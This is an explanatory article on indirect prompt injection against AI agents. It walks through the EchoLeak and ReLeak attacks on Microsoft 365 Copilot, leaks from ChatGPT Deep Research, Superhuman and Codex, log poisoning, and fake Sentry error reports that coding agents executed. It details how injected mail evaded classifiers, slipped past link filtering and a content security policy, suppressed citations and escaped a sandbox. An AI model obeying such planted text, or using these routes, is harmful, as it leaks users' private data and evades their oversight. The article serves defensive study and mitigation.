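# Indirect prompt injection against AI agents that handle mail, logs and credentials

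## How text an agent reads can become an instruction it follows

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, programs that use a language model to read material and act on it through tools such as mail or a file system. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will later read, such as an e-mail, log entry or web page, and the model follows them as if its own user had written them. If the agent can reach passwords or private messages, it may send them to a stranger. The attacker doesn't need to crack a password or find a flaw in the mail program. Researchers first described the attack systematically in 2023, and the UK's cyber-security agency doubts that changes to the model alone will ever fully prevent it.

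### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" from readers. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Suppose a user asks such an agent to summarise the morning's inbox.

The software around the model first builds a prompt, the text that the model will continue. It contains the user's request, standing instructions from the company that runs the agent, and a description of each available tool. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it produces a tool call, a request for outside software to fetch the latest messages. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own"; the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation. The mail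 software returns the messages, and the agent's software adds them to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The model then produces either another tool call, such as one to open an attachment, or the summary. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool.

The software that carries out an agent's tool calls could also refuse them. But in a plain agent, it has no basis for deciding which to refuse, because a request to send mail has the same form whether the user's words led to it or a stranger's did.

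Text also stays in the prompt after the agent has finished with it. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each new prompt in OpenAI's coding agent Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and that the history carries over when the user sends another message. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request. Until the software condenses the history to save space, a message the agent opened at the second step is still in the prompt at the fortieth.

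### One sequence of tokens

A model's context is everything it receives at a given step. A chat window displays the context as separate messages with separate authors, which is an abstraction of the user interface, according to *Messages and Special Tokens*, a chapter in a course on agents from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Software joins the messages end to end and converts them into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model then continues that sequence.

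A model is told who wrote each message only through additional tokens. The software puts special markers around each message to show whether it came from the operator (the "system" role), the user, the model itself (the "assistant") or a tool. Models learn in training what these markers mean, and software does not enforce the boundaries between messages. The choice of markers is a convention, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, whose developers chose different ones. Either model would perform far worse with the wrong markers. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the model's own turn, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it.

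Developers rank the roles by priority. Bolin lists the order in OpenAI's interface, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the model should take tool output into account but never obey it. But the model has only learned this ranking, and no separate check enforces it, as an operating system's does before a protected file is opened. The experiments of Ye and colleagues suggest that models infer who is speaking more from how a passage sounds than from its label.

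The labels that mark where text came from can overlap. When a developer's own code runs a tool, it returns the result to Anthropic's interface in a message with the user's role, where an inner label identifies it as a tool result. A stranger's e-mail retrieved this way therefore has the same outer label as the owner's request.

### Direct and indirect injection

The first widely discussed case was a direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user and the target is the application developer's instructions to the model. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes an experiment in which Riley Goodside told OpenAI's model GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to drop the task and output a joke phrase, which GPT-3 followed.

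In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. They ask for help with no ill intent, and the hostile instructions arrive in text someone else wrote. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and gave the first systematic account of it. They sorted the threats by effect into information theft, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service. They also listed the ways an attacker can deliver the instructions: leaving them on a web page for a search to turn up, sending them by e-mail, tricking the user into pasting them, or hiding them in an image.

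Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they show that such attacks could work on products of the time but not how often they would. The researchers also made an observation that is especially relevant to agents. An attacker may not need to script the attack in detail, because a model given only a goal can work out some of the steps itself.

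Their list of threats included personal assistants that read mail, have access to personal data and can send mail. The inbox example becomes such a case if an outsider sends the user one more message, asking the assistant to forward an account-recovery mail to the outsider's address. The recovery mail lets whoever holds it set a new password for some other service. It is in the same inbox, and the agent can send mail.

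When the mail software returns the morning's messages, the outsider's request enters the model's context alongside the user's. The model may correctly report in its summary that a stranger has made an odd request, or it may make a tool call that forwards the recovery mail. If it makes the call, the agent's software sends the mail from the user's account with the user's permissions, and the mail server handles the request like any other valid one.

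Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, put this failure into a formula. Let I be the instructions, D the data that tools return and A the attacker's text, and let ‖ mean that one text joins another. In slightly simplified form, the attack has worked when

LLM(I, D ‖ A) ≈ LLM(I ‖ A, D)

The left side shows the attacker's text in the data, where it really is, and the right side shows it among the instructions. The model's output is nearly the same in both cases, so the attacker might as well have written part of the user's request.

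Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own safety rules. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them. The confusion also makes well-behaved models seem safer than they are. Users ask agents to forward mail every day, so a model that would never give out a dangerous recipe can still forward mail at an attacker's request.

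### Why SQL injection is a poor guide

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor can type punctuation that ends the data and then add a command of their own. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

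In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which makes a fuller argument that comparing the two does harm. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote it for security professionals who assume that the two problems are alike.

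In a database, executing instructions is a separate operation from storing or comparing data, and parameterised queries work by enforcing that separation. A language model has no such separation to enforce. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one candidate has hidden a line in their CV asking for approval. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line both enter the model as tokens, and both affect its prediction of the next token.

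Developers have tried using filters to detect attacks, training models to prioritize real instructions, and marking data to separate it from instructions. David C regards these methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. David C still thinks some of them are worth using because they make attacks harder. But some risk will remain, so buyers should be wary of any product whose maker claims it stops prompt injection, and a language model may be a bad choice for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

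No mechanism inside the model guarantees that data stays data. David C predicts that training will probably never supply a good enough substitute. Even without a guarantee, a model could in principle ignore the outsider's request nearly every time. How much protection that gives depends on the attacker, who can rephrase the message and send it again. Willison calls the 95% detection rate that vendors advertise a failing grade in web security.

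### The confused deputy

David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a phrase adapted from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

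Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when somebody granted the compiler an extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which to use for a given file. Attempts to patch this with rules went badly, and the conditions under which a program could open a file grew until Hardy counted fourteen "and"s and "or"s in them.

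Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing records without already having one.

Like the compiler, the inbox agent holds real authority from its owner, and an outsider with no authority can steer it. However, the compiler's fix would not work reliably for the agent. The compiler ran a fixed program, so once it had a way to specify whose authority it was using, it would do so correctly every time. A language model would first have to work out from the token sequence whose request it was acting on, and it cannot do that reliably.

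David C concludes from this that designers should focus on limiting what a fooled deputy can do, and should set those limits in ordinary software around the model. One rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. An agent that had just opened a stranger's message would then have no rights over the mailbox, because the stranger has none. Some recent designs apply a related idea and keep the agent's plan separate from the data it reads.

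### Three conditions for data theft

A chatbot without tools, fooled in the same way, can do little more than write something false or foolish. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to exploit. Willison narrows this down, for theft, to three conditions that must hold together:

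- The agent has access to private data.
- It takes in untrusted text, meaning text that someone other than the user or the operator could have written.
- It has some way to send data to a place where an outsider can read it, which security people call exfiltration.

The third covers more than sending mail. An agent that cannot send mail can still leak data by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click, because a web request can carry data.

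These conditions apply only to theft. An agent that can delete mail can do harm even if it has no way to send data out. Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security*, which uses a mail agent and a hostile spam message as its example, therefore counts the ability to change things alongside the ability to communicate.

In June 2025 Willison listed attacks of this type that researchers had reported against seventeen products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. He writes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. This is some evidence that blocking that route is a practical remedy, since it doesn't require a model that ignores injected instructions. The remedy helps less when users assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages people to combine tools from different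 makers, and a combination can meet all three conditions even when no single tool does.

In the inbox example each condition can go separately, at a different price.

The first safeguard is to remove the agent's access to private data. If its mailbox holds only public enquiries and recovery mails go elsewhere, an outsider's request may still influence the model, but the agent has no recovery mail to forward. The worst it can do is send a pointless message or write a bad summary. This hardly works for a personal inbox, because the whole inbox is private. Software that withheld only the recovery mails would protect the user's accounts but leave the rest of the mail exposed.

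If an agent reads no untrusted text, no outsider's request can enter its context, so it can keep its access to private data and its ability to send messages without risk from this attack. But nearly all mail comes from other people, so such an agent could do little more than summarise the user's own notes. Accepting mail only from known senders reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a colleague may forward a stranger's message.

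The route out is the easiest of the three to remove here, because an agent can write a summary without sending anything. The model may still follow the outsider's instruction and request that the recovery mail be sent, but the software has no tool that would send it. *Agentic Email*, an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, describes one person who works this way, with an agent that has read-only access to the mail and no internet connection. The agent writes draft replies to a file for a human to review, and the file is plain text so that formatting cannot hide instructions.

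Such an arrangement works only if every route is closed, including any images that the program displaying the summary would fetch from the web. The outsider would also still have some influence over what the user reads. The summary could omit a warning or recommend a harmful link, and Greshake and colleagues counted manipulated summaries as a threat in their own right.

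## The EchoLeak and ReLeak mail flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers office workers' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal this material by sending an employee a single e-mail. The employee never had to open it. Cato Networks bought Aim that September, and on 3 December 2026 the same research team published three more attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Microsoft had fixed all of these flaws before the researchers published them. All the attacks start with Copilot reading an outsider's e-mail, and they differ mostly in how the data gets out.

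### What Copilot reads

When an employee asks Copilot a question, software first searches the company's systems for related material and adds what it finds to the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In the original disclosure, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025), who heads the team that found the flaw, writes that the search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history. Only people inside the organisation can query Copilot, but anyone can email them, and Copilot's search covers those emails too.

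Copilot therefore met two of Willison's three conditions for data theft as soon as a company switched it on: it had private data and it took in outsiders' text. The third condition is a way to send data out. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send mail on its own. The two George Washington University researchers worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack. Data could still leave through Copilot's answers, because a browser displays them and browsers load content from the web.

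### From the mail to the outsider's server

Ordinary mail security looks for malware and spam, and this mail was only text. Microsoft had also put a separate classifier in front of the model to detect injected instructions. Ravia's team got past it by wording the mail's requests as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning an assistant. Such requests are hard to filter out because much office mail consists of one person asking another to do something. Ravia adds that good collections of real attacks are scarce, so developers have little data to train such a classifier on.

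Copilot then had to retrieve the mail when the employee asked about something else. Retrieval software picks out items whose meaning is close to the question, so it would rarely select a mail about a single subject. The team wrote theirs to cover many routine office subjects, and in their demonstration Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. The attack is "zero-click" in the limited sense that the employee doesn't open, click or approve anything, but the mail has no effect until they ask Copilot a question that retrieves it.

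At this point, Copilot did not keep the outsider's mail separate from the company's documents. Reddy and Gujral treat this as a breach of least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. They argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had been designed never to use mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects.

Once the mail was in the context, the model followed the instructions in it. The attacker requested the most sensitive material the model could access, so they didn't need to know what the company had. The model could select what to steal from the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as names. This was an instance of the improvising that Greshake and colleagues had observed.

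Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares this to a program with few rights using a more privileged program to reach protected files, much as Hardy's user did with the compiler. Ravia thinks the clearest warning sign was that the mail referred to information outside itself.

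Accounts of EchoLeak differ on why the model obeyed the attacker. Reddy and Gujral write that attackers exploited its "helpfulness and contextual reasoning". Ravia emphasizes capability, arguing that the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was good enough at following complicated instructions to carry out an attacker's. Neither account compares GPT-4 with a more reluctant or less capable model, so EchoLeak doesn't show which trait made the model comply.

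The mail then led Copilot to write an answer containing a web address with the stolen data in it. Anyone who opened that address would send the data to the server's owner. Microsoft had foreseen this, and its software removed outside links from Copilot's answers before the employee saw them. But the text format Copilot uses allows several ways of writing a link, and the software recognised only the usual one.

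A user has to click a link, but a browser fetches images automatically when it displays a page. The removal software had the same flaw for images as for links, so an image address with data in it also survived. The browser blocked the attack at this stage because Microsoft had set a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which Copilot's page may load images, and an outsider's server was not on it.

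The policy allowed the browser to contact many of Microsoft's own services. The researchers looked for one that would fetch another address on request and found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal sites, but that route required the employee to accept a stranger's invitation. They found another in Teams, the company's chat program, that required nothing from the employee. The browser contacted the Teams service, as the policy allowed, and the service then contacted the outsider's server and passed on the address with the data in it. The policy worked as written, but it controls only which addresses the browser contacts, not what the service at an approved address does next.

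Copilot normally cites its sources, and a citation of the mail might have alerted the employee. But the mail contained an instruction not to cite it, which Copilot followed. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

The protections in this chain failed for different reasons. The filter had to classify text by its meaning, and an attacker can always reword the text. Link removal and the browser's list applied fixed rules with gaps that programmers can find and close.

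### Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak

According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft began fixing it in April and finished the patch in May. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack before then. Customers did not have to install the patch, because Microsoft applied it on its own servers.

On 11 June 2025, Microsoft published its advisory on EchoLeak, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and thanked Aim for reporting it. Microsoft described it as "AI command injection in M365 Copilot". INCIBE, the Spanish cyber-security institute, accordingly files it under command injection in its record *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a category much older than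 language models. David C's objection to the comparison with SQL injection also applies to that label, because the EchoLeak mail consisted of ordinary sentences.

Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but does not explain how Microsoft established this. Microsoft's server records would be much better evidence than a lack of reports from victims, which would be poor evidence because victims would have seen so little.

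Aim had a commercial interest in the story. Ravia's article presents EchoLeak as the first of its kind and ends by recommending guardrails that the firm had developed against this type of attack. Microsoft's rating and repair confirm that the flaw was real and serious, but its novelty is more debatable. Willison called it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products, in a note on the disclosure also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Aim demonstrated that the chain worked but did not publish an attack success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack would have succeeded.

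Reddy and Gujral also set out which defences would have broken the chain, in a table that rates eight measures against six elements of the attack. Four of the eight stop the click-free leak in their assessment:

- a list of permitted and forbidden web addresses
- a stricter browser policy
- an intermediary that fetches only images whose addresses carry a valid signature
- a person who approves any use of outside content

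They say that labelling outside text and using only internal sources by default address the model's confusion of scope but do not stop the leak. Scanning outgoing traffic for personal data does not stop it either.

The ratings are reasoned guesses. A note on the table mentions "our tests", but the two researchers state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. The low rating for internal sources is also hard to reconcile with their claim that EchoLeak would fail by design if outsiders' mail stayed out of internal answers. Perhaps they meant that this default would still let data out if an attacker found another way in. Either way, the measures they credit with stopping the leak mostly target the route by which data leaves.

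### ReLeak's three ways out

After EchoLeak, Copilot gained new abilities, including writing files and running code. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) announced three new zero-click attack chains on behalf of Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim's research team. The fullest press accounts are *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the mail") (Antipov, 2026) and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

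All three chains begin as EchoLeak did. An employee makes an ordinary request, and Copilot retrieves an unread mail and follows the instructions in it, using the employee's access rights. Faisal reports that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions stopped none of the three. The later steps differ from chain to chain.

| Way out | Where the data was | What sent it to the outsider | Patched in 2026 |
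|---|---|---|---|
| Image address (CVE-2026-124115) | In the address of an image in Copilot's answer | Microsoft's search service Bing, after the browser loaded the image | 15 November |
| Saved file link (CVE-2026-124132) | In a link inside a document that Copilot created | Microsoft's background processing of stored files | 11 November |
| Executed code (CVE-2026-78501) | In a program that Copilot ran | The program itself, directly | 17 September |

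The image route is the same as EchoLeak's, except that it goes through Bing, which was already among the approved image sources that Ravia listed in 2025. Varonis had also used Bing to get data out of Copilot a few months before Cato did. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, one click could expose an employee's mail, meeting details, private files and the login codes that many services require in addition to a password and often send by mail. Okemwa (2026) reported the same exposure in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the victim had to click on a genuine Microsoft link but didn't have to type anything. The link contained the instructions, so this attack did not depend on Copilot retrieving a planted mail.

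Microsoft declared SearchLeak fully mitigated in its advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*. Cato nevertheless reported a no-click leak through Bing between late July and late August. Antipov describes the two channels as similar. Microsoft's and Cato's accounts don't necessarily conflict, because SearchLeak chained three weaknesses, and fixing any one of them would have broken that chain while leaving Bing usable as the last step of another.

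The second ReLeak route used Copilot's ability to save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document. The injected instructions made Copilot put a link carrying confidential data into such a file, and Microsoft's servers then sent the data out during their routine processing of stored files. In Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, whether or not the employee opened the document, so closing the Copilot window after a suspicious answer would not have prevented the leak.

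The third route went through Copilot's code interpreter, which uses a sandbox, an isolated environment, to run programs that the model writes. Antipov reports that Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic would enter or leave sandboxes of this type. Cato's researchers got past the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, and its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review.

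The sandbox failure matters most for the argument that designers should rely on software around the model. Copilot's documented block on network traffic should have held even if an attacker had fully manipulated the model, but traffic could still get out. For anyone building on such a product, AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) draws the sensible lesson that a documented block can fail in practice. In August, Knight (2026) reported in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* that Rubrik Zero Labs had also escaped from Copilot's sandbox, with the help of one Word document. A network block still has an advantage over a filter, because its intended behavior is exact and a tester can check whether any traffic gets out.

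Agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools can also use the interpreter. Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those agents.

Cato's team used AI agents to help find all this. Under the researchers' direction, the agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. An automated attacker loses little time or effort when it is refused, and it can learn something from the refusal about what to try next.

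Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. The sandbox repair followed within about seven weeks, while the Bing route stayed open for at least twelve. Microsoft again made the repairs on its own servers and told customers they did not need to act. When Cato published, it knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

It concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Faisal's reason was that Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. The three chains support that point, but they are weaker evidence of how good the filter is, because researchers publish the attacks that get through. A filter that stopped 99% of attempts would leave the same three chains in the published record as one that stopped none. Cato also sells security for AI systems, so it benefits when customers doubt Microsoft's built-in protection.

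### The same leaks in other assistants

In September 2025 the security firm Radware disclosed a flaw that leaked data through ChatGPT's Deep Research function, an agent that browses the web and can read a connected Gmail account. An outsider's email carried instructions in tiny or white text, and an ordinary research task was enough to trigger the leak. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), the data went out directly from OpenAI's servers. Companies often monitor the traffic leaving their own computers, but that monitoring would have missed this leak.

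In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request. In ShadowLeak, both the agent and its outbound connection ran on OpenAI's machines, so only OpenAI could have blocked or logged the traffic. ReLeak's file route also left that control with the provider, because Microsoft's servers sent the data. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates Radware's report of ShadowLeak to 18 June 2025 and OpenAI's patch to early August. OpenAI also confirmed the flaw.

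The mail program Superhuman had a flaw closer to EchoLeak. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack in which a user asks for a summary of recent mail and one of the emails contains injected instructions. Superhuman's assistant then sends the contents of other emails to an outsider through an image address. In PromptArmor's tests, a single answer could leak several sensitive emails in full, including financial, legal and medical material, or parts of more than forty. PromptArmor sells monitoring for AI products, but Superhuman confirmed the problem by fixing it.

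Superhuman, like Microsoft, had a list of approved image sources, and the list included the address of Google Docs. Google's online forms share that address and store what visitors submit for the form's owner to read, so an attacker could use a form to collect stolen mail. Willison, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identified the Google Docs entry as the root cause. The mistake was easy to make because Google Docs is a reputable service, and whoever approved it was presumably thinking of pictures in documents.

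Removing the entry would not have been enough, because Superhuman's assistant could also open any address to look things up on the web, and no list of image sources applied to those requests. PromptArmor showed that injected instructions could make the assistant open an address containing the user's mail. A related product, Superhuman Go, could read a web page and the user's inbox in the same task. It leaked financial data from a mail after the user asked about a page of online reviews.

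Superhuman responded quickly. PromptArmor reported the flaw on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed a first fix on Tuesday. It extended the fix to other parts of its products on 18 December. PromptArmor reported further findings on 5 January, and Superhuman patched them by 11 January.

OpenAI's Codex could leak data by the same route. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes an injected mail that led Codex to send a user's mails to an outsider's Google form, again through an image. Superhuman's fix could not protect Codex users, because each vendor keeps its own list.

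### What closing one exit achieves

Blocking a route that attackers use to send data out works even if the model obeys them. When the service runs on the vendor's servers, every customer gets the patch at once. The attacker then has to find another route. EchoLeak's finders went through a long list of Microsoft's services before they found a suitable one.

The patch leaves the first half of the chain in place. An outsider can still put a mail in front of Copilot, and Copilot may still follow the instructions in it. Microsoft did some work on that half too. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside communications out of some contexts. But ReLeak shows that an injected mail could still reach the model and steer it a year later.

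From then on, the number of exits for stolen data depends on what the product can do. An assistant that only displays text has few, while one that also displays images, saves documents and runs programs has several, each in different software that a different team may maintain. The programmers who wrote Microsoft's background file processing had little reason to think of it as a channel for stolen mail, but it became one when Copilot began to write the files. So a vendor that closes exits as researchers report them will tend to fall behind one that checks each new feature for exits before release.

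The succession of flaws probably makes Copilot's record look worse than it is. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports another case from August 2026, a leak called CoSnitch that Varonis found and Microsoft patched. But more people are looking for flaws, with better tools, and Microsoft said in its SearchLeak advisory that it published the advisory purely for transparency, since customers had nothing to do. Under the older practice of fixing flaws silently, several of these might never have become public. The number of disclosures therefore can't show whether Copilot is getting leakier or more researchers are examining it.

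The time before each repair is a firmer measure. EchoLeak stayed open for around four months after Aim reported it, and customers had no setting that would have protected them. Any attacker who found the same route in that time could have used it against them. No one knows of an attacker who did, but that depended on researchers looking for the flaw first.

A vendor could block one type of data leak by not displaying images from any address that the model has written. This would have blocked EchoLeak, ReLeak's Bing route and Superhuman's Google form without requiring the vendor to judge which services are trustworthy. Users would lose some illustrations, and files and code would still need their own limits.

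A stronger defence is to restrict which sources the assistant can read together. PromptArmor found the same insecure images in Grammarly's document assistant, but the risk was low because that assistant seemed to process only the user's current document and questions, so it seldom handled private data alongside an outsider's text. Reddy and Gujral propose something similar for Copilot, which would draw answers from internal sources unless the employee asks for outside ones. They accept that Copilot would then miss relevant information. For example, checking whether a client's latest mail agrees with the signed contract requires reading both, so the separation would have to be lifted for that question.

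## Planted error reports and the LogJack test of agents that read logs

A log, the record a program keeps of what it did and what went wrong, can contain text written by strangers. This is less obvious than it is with email, because a log looks like the company's own writing. Engineers now ask agents to read logs, work out why something failed and repair it, so these agents often have permission to run commands or change settings. In 2026 the security firm Tenet Security twice demonstrated that strangers' text in logs could take over an agent, and an independent researcher tested how often eight models would follow instructions in such text.

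### How strangers' words get into a log

Programs usually copy the input that caused an error into the error message, so that an engineer can see what the program was handling when it failed. If someone types a long paragraph into the postcode field of a shop's order form and the program that checks postcodes crashes, the log entry will contain the time, the program's name, the type of error and the paragraph. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that any ordinary user whose input causes an error can put text in the log this way, without special access.

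Security software keeps similar records of requests it has refused, so that people investigating an attempted break-in can see what the attacker sent. This was fairly safe while only people read the entries. An agent investigating the postcode crash receives the paragraph in its context alongside genuine system messages, and it may mistake the paragraph for an instruction, as it may with a line in an e-mail.

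A company could stop recording the input, but its engineers would then lose the detail they most need. Shortening or cleaning the input is a compromise, but some programs did neither. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, describes a flaw that the security firm Eye Security found in OpenClaw, an assistant that connects to mail, cloud services and the user's own computer. OpenClaw can read its own logs to troubleshoot itself. When a computer connected to it, OpenClaw logged some of the details that the computer supplied about itself, unaltered. These details could include nearly 15 kilobytes of text, or well over two thousand words. Anyone who could reach an OpenClaw installation over the internet could have written to its log.

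In Eye Security's test, OpenClaw noticed the planted text, raised an alert and refused to act on it. The firm therefore classed the flaw as a risk of indirect prompt injection rather than a way to run commands, and OpenClaw's maintainers patched it before Kerkhofs published. Eye Security sells monitoring, but its claims are modest. The test showed that an outsider's text could reach the agent, but not how often the agent would have followed a better-written attempt.

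### Fake error reports in Sentry

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from other companies' software, including code that runs in website visitors' browsers. That code contains a key that identifies the account a report belongs to. Sentry intends the key to be public, and any visitor can find it in the page's source. Anyone with the key can submit reports but cannot read them, which was a sensible limit when developers, rather than AI agents, read the reports.

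In June 2026 Tenet described how its researchers used such keys to submit reports of errors that never happened. Each fake report included a fix formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through the Model Context Protocol, mistook the fix for genuine guidance and ran the program it recommended. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the technique worked with popular coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor) on Windows, macOS and automated cloud systems.

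A coding agent can usually run programs on the developer's own machine. These programs have the developer's permissions and can send data themselves. Tenet's researchers controlled the program in their planted error reports and used it to confirm that an agent had run it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a real attacker could have obtained credentials for code repositories, the addresses of private repositories and the contents of environment variables, where developers often keep access keys.

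Tenet stresses that ordinary security products do not flag the attack, because the developer authorised the agent and the agent is allowed to run programs. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with the developer's authority in place of the compiler's. Tenet's criticism is fair for products that look only for unauthorised behaviour, but a rule requiring the developer's approval before any new program runs would have interrupted the attack at the last step.

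The researchers also instructed the agents in the system prompt to treat whatever their tools returned as untrusted, but the agents ran the program anyway. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent that finds what looks like a real problem reasons its way to a fix, then treats the fix as the result of its own investigation. In his account, the agent doesn't apply the warning because it no longer treats the fix as outside data.

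That is plausible, but Tenet has not offered an experiment that distinguishes it from simpler explanations. For example, the agent may correctly identify Sentry as the source of the fix and trust Sentry. Shah's results, discussed below, include a model that gave this reason for its action.

### What the 85% and the "more than 100 organizations" count

Most accounts of the June demonstration give a success rate of 85% and a count of more than 100 organisations. A reader could easily combine these figures and conclude that the attack worked at 85% of the organisations.

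Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), dated 9 June, supports a different reading of the second figure. The firm writes that it "saw 100+ agents act on injected errors in controlled testing", which counts only agents that obeyed. Hackread describes the same group as organisations whose AI assistants ran Tenet's validation code, among them a technology company worth about $250 billion. The Hacker News instead describes them as the organisations Tenet tested the attack against. If Tenet's wording is right, the 85% success rate cannot be a share of this group.

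"Controlled" here seems to mean that Tenet controlled the program, not that everything happened in its laboratory. Tenet says it confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. This is better evidence of a practical danger than a laboratory success, because the agents at these organisations had whatever settings and safeguards their owners had given them.

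Accounts of the 85% success rate disagree about which agents it covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* applies it to the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, applies it to Claude Code alone and attributes the hundred-odd agents to separate rounds of testing. Neither gives the number of attempts. The safest reading is that agents in Tenet's tests ran the program in 85% of attempts after reading a planted error. The figure doesn't measure how often an agent at an ordinary company would read one.

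Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed, meaning that their public Sentry key would accept a fake report. Many of them may not use an agent to read their reports, and those that do are at risk only if the agent can also run programs.

Tenet had a reason to want large numbers. It concluded in its post that the only place left to catch the attack is in the agent while it runs, which is where its product works. Riley (2026), in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*, reported the firm's public launch on 17 June, eight days after the date on the post.

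### Sentry's reply

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry did turn on a filter across its service that blocks one specific string, which Hackread identifies as the text Tenet had used in its own validation. The filter would therefore not stop an attacker who used different text.

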